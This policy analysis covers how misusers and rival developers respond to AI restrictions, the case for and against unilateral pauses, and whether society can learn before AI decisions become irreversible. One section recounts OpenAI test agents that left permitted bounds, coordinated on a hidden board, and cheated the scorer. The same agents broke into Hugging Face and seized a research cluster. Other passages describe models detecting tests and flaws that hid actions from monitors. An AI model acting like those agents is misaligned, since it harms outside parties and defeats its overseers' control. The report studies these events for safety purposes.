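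## How misusers and rivals respond to AI restrictions

A safeguard's effect on determined misusers depends on how far the best alternative model lags behind the safeguarded one. By late 2026 researchers had measured that lag for hacking, but the evidence on how rival companies and states respond is more indirect.

### Where blocked misusers go

Developers can see misuse only on their own services. Financial Express relays a report that Anthropic disrupted attempts to use its Claude models for biological weapons research, for missile and drone software, and for a suspected Russia-linked spying campaign against Ukraine. Such reports suggest that some misusers prefer the strongest models even though weaker ones are free to download. But a company that closes an account can't tell whether its owner gave up, opened another account or moved to a different model.

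OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious use describes groups that used several companies' models at once, for example by having ChatGPT write prompts for another company's video generator. These groups know about the alternatives, but using two models together is different from switching models after a refusal.

A blocked hacker could easily switch to a downloadable model and would give up little besides quality. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download. The model helped with offensive hacking tasks and its safeguards didn't stop it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Downloadable models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance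 from just four months ago*.

### How far behind the alternatives are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its company's computers. Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between them. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched one from November 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the lag with one index of general ability and another for hacking.

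| Published | What the tests measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The two organisations use different tests, so the row doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

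The true lag may be longer than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's general index, the four-month lag would become nearly eight months. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, criticises the standard tests for running every model in a simple set-up instead of the coding tools that developers train it to use.

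A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability when progress comes in jumps. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in two closed models from April 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched only the models that came before them. CAISI could therefore judge GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models even though it was only months behind. A hacker whom OpenAI or Anthropic turned away that summer lost a lot of ability, though perhaps not for long.

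Restricting a model's hacking functions may also lengthen the lag before open models can replace them. Some developers use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. That is plausible, since a distilled model can learn little about hacking from a service that refuses to answer hacking questions.

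### Who gets Astra's hacking functions

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Axios reported that the company would limit the full hacking functions to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

People can use the same functions to find flaws, whether they want to exploit them or fix them. The target risk is that attackers use Astra, and the countervailing risk is that hospitals, small software companies and volunteer programmers outside the group leave open flaws that Astra would have found.

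Suppose, with invented figures, that Astra can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software that older models miss. If everyone has access, defenders fix 150 flaws a month, and attackers do $1 million of damage a month with each open flaw. Defenders fix the last flaw after 6.7 months. An average of 500 flaws are open during that time, so attackers do about $3.3 billion of damage.

If only the vetted group has access, it fixes 100 a month. A fifth of the damage continues, because some attackers find the flaws without Astra. Once an open model catches up, OpenAI lifts the limit. With a lag of four months, the damage is:

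- in the first four months, an average of 800 open flaws × $0.2 million × 4 months = $0.64 billion;
- in the next four, while everyone fixes the remaining 600, an average of 300 × $1 million × 4 months = $1.2 billion.

The total is about $1.8 billion. The last column of the next table assumes that OpenAI never lifts the limit and that the excluded defenders don't switch to the open model, perhaps because their employers forbid Chinese software.

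| Lag of open models | Everyone has access | Limit until open models catch up | Limit for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $3.3 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 4 months | $3.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 7 months | $3.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion |

If OpenAI lifts the limit in time, the limit reduces the damage as long as the vetted group's share of the fixing (100 out of 150 flaws a month, or two-thirds) is larger than the share of the damage that continues anyway (a fifth). The lag affects only the size of the reduction. If the group fixed only 20 flaws a month, or 13 per cent of the total, the limit would raise the damage to $3.6 billion with a four-month lag and $3.8 billion with a seven-month lag. Giving Astra's hacking functions to nobody would be worse, at $4.1 billion with a four-month lag. The choice of members therefore matters more than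 the size of the group, and a dozen companies that maintain browsers and operating systems would probably fix more flaws than hundreds of consultants.

A permanent limit does more harm than no limit if the lag is below about 2.4 months. OpenAI should therefore review the limit whenever an open model comes close to Astra, and it did plan to widen access over time.

Some defenders switch to open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt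 that fast.

The calculation is weakest on how quickly defenders act, because it treats a flaw as closed once somebody has written the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned public Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix can thus show attackers where the flaw is. If users take weeks to update, that delay is longer than the vetted group's head start.

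The calculation also leaves out rare disasters, such as an attack on a power grid. Including them would favour the limit if Astra made one much more likely. The calculation covers only what people do with Astra, and choosing users carefully doesn't address the possibility that the model itself is unsafe. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers-advice charity, says that researchers who tested the model found it could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that they told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

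### Safeguards that depend on competitors

In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

If every developer had such a clause, one careless company could lead the whole industry to loosen its safeguards. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 10 per cent chance a year of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 41 per cent, and the others could then follow.

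In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This gives rivals a different incentive from OpenAI's clause, because a rival can keep OpenAI's safeguards in place by matching them, while a rival that catches up with Anthropic removes Anthropic's reason to pause, however careful the rival is.

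In July 2026, 1,224 people at leading AI companies described the same pressure in an open letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

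Competitive pressure probably grows as AI takes over more research. 80,000 Hours points out that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. If a competitor's AI systems could do all its research, the same pause might gain it several months, and the gap would keep growing.

### What Chinese developers did about chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a version with slower connections between chips, which complied with the rules until the government tightened them a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software it had adapted to the slow connections. American prosecutors have also charged several people with smuggling chips to China.

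The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates to compare American models with Chinese models that later reached similar scores. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Release | Score on Epoch AI's index | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (United States) | February 2025 | 142.0 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version (China) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 |
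| GPT-5 (United States) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 |

The Chinese developers came close to the American scores a few months later with about a tenth of the compute. Nearly all of Epoch AI's compute estimates for Chinese models released between May 2025 and January 2026 lie between 4 and 6 trillion trillion operations. Scores rose while compute barely changed, as one would expect if developers had too few chips to scale up and worked on efficiency and distillation instead.

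This shows that limiting developers' chips doesn't put a fixed limit on what their models can do, which matters for proposals to slow AI by capping the compute that goes into each model. 80,000 Hours compares such a cap with rationing a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. The evidence doesn't show that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient, because training methods improve everywhere, and OpenAI released a small open model in August 2025 that used about as much compute as the Chinese ones. It also doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how strong Chinese models would be if their developers could buy as many chips as they wanted.

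### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom ends his paper on the timing of superintelligence with fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. In five of them, someone sees the restriction and acts to protect their own interests.

| Strategic response on Bostrom's list | Who responds | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work continues elsewhere or in secret | Developers outside the rule | Chinese developers kept advancing under chip controls, but nobody has tried a pause |
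| Work moves to military projects that the rule exempts | Governments and their contractors | None yet |
| States see how important AI is and race harder | Rival states | None that separates this from the race already under way |
| Parties to a treaty cheat, or accuse each other of cheating | Governments | None for AI, since no such treaty exists |
| AI companies close ranks and play down the danger | Companies | Mixed, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter |

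In the other nine, nobody is trying to get around the pause. A pause might come too early and make people less willing to pause later, or produce rules that add paperwork without reducing risk. Warnings might be ignored and, if no disaster followed, discredit the people who gave them. A pause might also cause a recession, prolong the dangers of existing AI, require an oppressive system of enforcement, drive some campaigners to extremism or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. An analyst can treat most of these as ordinary countervailing risks. Bostrom also mentions a possible co-benefit, more money for safety research.

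How much rivals can exploit a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions. Nobody has to enforce such a pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he thinks that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A government ban can last longer, but it might push work abroad or into the military. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would prevent both, but it would be more likely to become permanent. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

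### Should a careful developer stop alone?

In November 2026 writers on AI safety argued over what a company should do if it thinks its own work could kill everyone and its rivals won't stop. The essayist Scott Alexander had criticised the strategy of "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Under this strategy, worried companies would stop, worried employees would resign and worried countries would restrict AI, whatever their rivals did. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended much of the strategy.

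Both would prefer "Plan A", an agreed global pause like the one in *AI 2040*, with checks against cheating. Alexander thinks it probably won't happen. In his fallback, "Plan C", the companies that care most about safety stay ahead, pause together when AI becomes really dangerous, use their lead to work on safety and release their system just before less careful rivals catch up. If those companies stopped now, the least careful would lead when it mattered most. Many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C, so Alexander thinks it is a mistake to give it up for a slightly better chance of a global pause. He puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 per cent of the time.

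Mowshowitz accepts that many good outcomes depend on the fallback and calls this Alexander's best point. But he thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason, and he rejects "someone else will do it". He also distinguishes between every careful person leaving and one more person leaving. One more resignation draws attention to the danger, which helps the campaign for a pause and may even help the fallback. He argues that the fallback may be close to hopeless, because the companies might carry out a workable safety plan badly, or have no good plan for what to do with a superintelligence that obeys them.

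The dispute depends largely on how well the fallback would work. Suppose people would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving under an agreed pause, and such a pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening if careful companies keep going. The next table, which also uses invented figures, shows how much stopping alone would have to raise that 10 per cent chance to be worthwhile.

| Chance of surviving without an agreed pause, if careful companies keep going | The same, if they stop | Chance of an agreed pause needed to justify stopping |
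|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 49% |
| 10% | 8% | 12% |

Someone who trusts the fallback should stop only if stopping makes a global pause about five times as likely, but a slight increase is enough for someone who thinks the fallback almost always fails. Alexander's opponents therefore don't have to believe that rivals would follow. They could expect little from the race even if the careful companies win it.

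The size of the lead is a weak point in Alexander's case. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve the safety problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. The best open models are only about 4 to 7 months behind by most measures, and rival closed developers may be closer.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C works only for people who are right to think they are the good side, and that every side thinks it is. Chinese developers could use the same reasoning to speed up. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said that his first choice was a mutual pause and his second was a pause among the most careful companies.

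Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its research on stronger models and moves the staff to safety and products, then resumes if nobody follows. This limits how much of its lead the company would lose. A company six months ahead could pause for two months and still be four months ahead, as long as its rivals' research didn't speed up. It would also learn whether rivals would follow, which both sides of the argument now have to guess. Irving admits that the company would have to act on ambiguous signs of what its rivals were doing, and companies seldom do that.

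### When others really will do it anyway

The claim that others will do it anyway is best supported in hacking, where open models have repeatedly matched closed ones within months. Even there, it is an assumption that most blocked misusers would switch to open models. For companies, the evidence is mainly their own policies and statements, which describe competitive pressure but don't show how a rival would respond to a real pause. Companies have sometimes followed each other towards caution. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of this. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller step than pausing, so this is only weak evidence that a pause would spread.

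The claim about how China would respond to American restraint is mostly an assumption. Chinese developers kept building AI when the United States tried to hold them back, but that doesn't show what they would do if American companies held themselves back.

Even where the claim is true, it justifies relaxing only some safeguards. Once one model will help a terrorist, a second adds little danger, because the terrorist needs only one. But the danger of losing control grows with each developer. Suppose two developers would each launch a system with an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 19 per cent, and it falls to 10 per cent if one developer stops. Stopping alone would raise the total risk only if it made the other developer reckless enough to push its own risk above 19 per cent.

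## Can society learn before an AI decision becomes irreversible?

Open models catch up with the strongest closed ones within months, so learning that a system is dangerous helps only if it happens quickly. Staged rules, which officials tighten or relax as evidence arrives, work only if warning signs appear before the worst harm, people understand them, and somebody is able and willing to act on them. If each of these three conditions has an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, all three are met only about half the time.

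The steps also have to fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

During 2026 AI companies and governments put every part of this inequality to the test, mostly without meaning to.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. By the time people understood what exhaust fumes did to their lungs, they had built their cities around driving.

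Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised societies to prefer technologies that are easy to correct and do limited damage if the choice turns out to be wrong. Arrow and Fisher's argument shows when waiting is worthwhile, whereas Collingridge focuses more on what people build.

A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to correct than the car, because one company can withdraw it in an afternoon. But an AI system, unlike exhaust fumes, might behave differently when someone tests it, so people could still not know about a danger after they had come to depend on the system.

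### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and use a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards its customers' models have. It intended the agents to work separately and offline. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

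| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One agent left a note for others during a training run | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw this and some of the messages |
| June 26 | Became administrators of an internal software store | |
| July 4 to 8 | Overloaded the store, then set up a new message board in it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which wiped the old messages, and restarted the tests |
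| July 11 to 12 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| July 19 to 21 | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | An alarm went off, and OpenAI traced the attack and admitted its part |

The warnings came early enough for OpenAI to act before the break-in, which happened about 46 days after the unauthorised internet access. But OpenAI took 54 days to start stopping the tests, and spent almost all of that time working out what was happening. The staff who dealt with the July outage didn't know that agents were talking to each other, so they repaired what looked like an ordinary security fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face responded faster, and had caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according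 to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Another warning was that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't find a proper solution kept trying riskier ones. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got it, so they attacked Hugging Face for no gain in their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One that hesitated went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

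OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes that about 1,200 agents used the board, found a universal way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. But OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They therefore had no mandate to examine May and June, when the company could have prevented the attack.

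METR wants future investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's questions, such as whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies deal with the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the July investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, but a more capable system could plausibly hide its activity better, so a year without a known incident wouldn't prove that the problem had been solved.

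### What the companies changed

OpenAI's main remedy is to have other AI models watch what an agent does and read its written reasoning. It already used such monitors before July, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, since the company refined its monitoring knowing what the agents had done. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that an alarm of the most serious kind is false, and otherwise should pause the work. With a day's notice, 30 minutes would have been quick enough.

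Monitoring takes money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. By November the company had also built a central switch for stopping models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that each research task needs the switch's permission before a model produces more output, and that the model stops within 35 seconds if someone withdraws permission. If the switch breaks, every model stops.

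Since July OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In August OpenAI also described incidents in tests run by two outside groups. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, while the security company Irregular had meant to keep agents offline but set up its test wrongly.

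Gans's "lab learning" assumes that tests do no harm, but these tests did. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic has temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so offline tests are safer but less informative. A regulator deciding how realistic to make a test therefore faces a small risk-risk trade-off.

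### Why test results are hard to read

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours, and the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months. It would pass 40 hours in a little over five months, but the test could show only that it was at least 16 hours. A better test needs longer tasks, which take people longer to write and check, so testers can fall behind when the decision about safeguards depends on their results.

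Results also depend on the instructions and software a model runs with. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. The lower rate is the relevant one for customers, but the higher rate matters for OpenAI's own research and for anyone who can run a similar model without the extra protection.

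Rare failures are hard to detect in testing. If a model attacks other systems in 1 run out of 5,000, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A company that runs a million such tasks a day would see about 200 attacks a day. Public use can therefore reveal what a reasonable amount of testing misses, as Gans argues, but only after some people have been harmed.

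Models such as GPT-6 Astra can sometimes tell that they are in a test, so a safe result may prove little. The July agents went further and studied how the scoring program worked, and investigators know this mainly because the agents wrote down their reasoning. That evidence may not last, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies adopt shared limits on AI capability and prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes one. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.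 Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. The first limit is more promising because it would depend on whether people can still monitor the model. A company can test that directly by planting examples of bad behaviour in its own records and checking whether the monitors find them.

### Five stops in six months

Between June and November 2026, the US government and the two leading American developers stopped or delayed work on advanced AI five times.

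| Who stopped what | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US government: foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | From June 12 | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1 |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28 |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Training resumed without internet access |
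| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 instead |
| Anthropic: pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | November to January, or longer | Still delayed in early December |

The government's order was the fastest. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, quotes Anthropic's statement that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and forbade access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which customers were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other developers to consider checking their users' nationality. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, customers regained access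 to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the order.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic had to guess what the government was worried about, and customers lost the model for almost three weeks without knowing what risk this reduced. The order shows that a government can act within hours, but people learn little from a stop if nobody explains the reason for it.

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and an August 7 finding that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The company used the pause to strengthen its defences. On September 20, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI says one of its monitors caught this, which would be a great improvement on May, but the first round of repairs hadn't closed every route.

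The second pause produced more learning in a shorter time. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its own restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training after 11 days. Information like this gives a delay its quasi-option value. But METR and Redwood said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. They also said they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs.

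Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) links OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra to a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company released the model's successor about seven weeks later. A company loses little by withholding a weak product, so this decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's willingness to act than the training pauses are.

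Anthropic's delay is the only one of the company decisions that didn't follow an incident or a bad test result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause but thinks developers should slow down enough to steer. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reprints on LessWrong, he says Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's behaviour and protect its weights from theft. If rivals don't slow down as well, the six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones.

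*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when the work is good enough to resume. It accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's October stock-market listing documents mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The objection still holds for the decision to restart, which each company made for itself. Outside evaluators have begun working with Anthropic, which should help if they can publish their findings.

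All of these stops were short compared with the investigations METR wants. Eleven days is long enough to find and repair software flaws, but probably not to find out why a model started looking for them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement. He is right that no company can wait for years by itself, but the evidence from 2026 isn't enough to tell whether the necessary research would take two years or twenty.

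The time available may also be shrinking. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) mentions a METR study that found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a dangerous ability would otherwise take a year to develop from its first signs, at double the speed it would take six months, and investigators would have to work twice as fast. AI might help them read records, but they would have to either trust the models they were investigating or use different ones.

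### Laws and emergency orders

Lawmakers work more slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024 with most of its duties due later. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, originally had until August 2026 to comply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which entered into force that month, had moved the deadline to December 2, 2027 for most of them and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The 2027 deadline is more than six and a half years after the proposal. The 16-month postponement alone is about seven times as long as the 70 days between the agents' first message to each other and OpenAI's public admission.

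The delay had a sensible reason, since European standards bodies hadn't finished the standards that would tell companies how to comply. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the postponed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and medicine. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine their developers and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act mainly covers models companies put on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the July attack. Amodei proposes that American legislation require risk assessments for models companies use internally too. OpenAI's proposal for shared ceilings doesn't specify who would enforce them.

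A legislature that acts slowly can still prepare for emergencies by granting powers in advance. The June order against Fable 5 took only hours because American officials already had the legal authority to control exports, but they had no duty to give reasons. A law could let an agency stop a model immediately but cancel the order after, say, 30 days unless the agency shows its evidence to an independent reviewer. The agency would then have to gather evidence during the stop, and the developer could dispute it. The law would also need to require developers to report incidents, including ones during training, because the agency can't act on a danger it never hears about.

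### What people can still undo

Decisions about AI differ greatly in how long people have to learn from them.

| Decision | How fast people can reverse it | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Giving customers access through the developer's own service | Within hours, as with Fable 5 | Help that a misuser has already received |
| Using a model inside the company | In 35 seconds at OpenAI, once someone decides to | Data that agents have copied, or damage to other companies |
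| Training a stronger model | Staff can stop a run or isolate the result | The time and money |
| Publishing a model's weights | Never | Every copy |
| Losing control of a system | Possibly never | Possibly everything |

Staged rules suit customer access and most deployment, provided that customers can manage without the model for a while. Hospitals and banks could prepare for that by keeping an older system ready. This would follow Collingridge's advice, since the disruption caused by switching off a model depends largely on how its users have prepared.

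Internal use is less safe than its row in the table indicates. OpenAI was able to end the July attack because the model ran on the company's own computers, where staff could stop the tests and lock away the weights. But by July 19 the agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A later system with the same access might disable a monitor or an off switch, which would make a reversible decision irreversible without anyone choosing that. The inequality therefore has to hold before the system can interfere, so a company should test its off switch against its strongest model before giving that model wider access.

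OpenAI's monitors, its 30-minute rule and its central switch all work on its own computers, so they wouldn't protect anyone from a model whose weights it had published. OpenAI expects that open models will soon be about as capable as its July agents. If the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured for hacking applies here, such models would appear between about November 2026 and February 2027.
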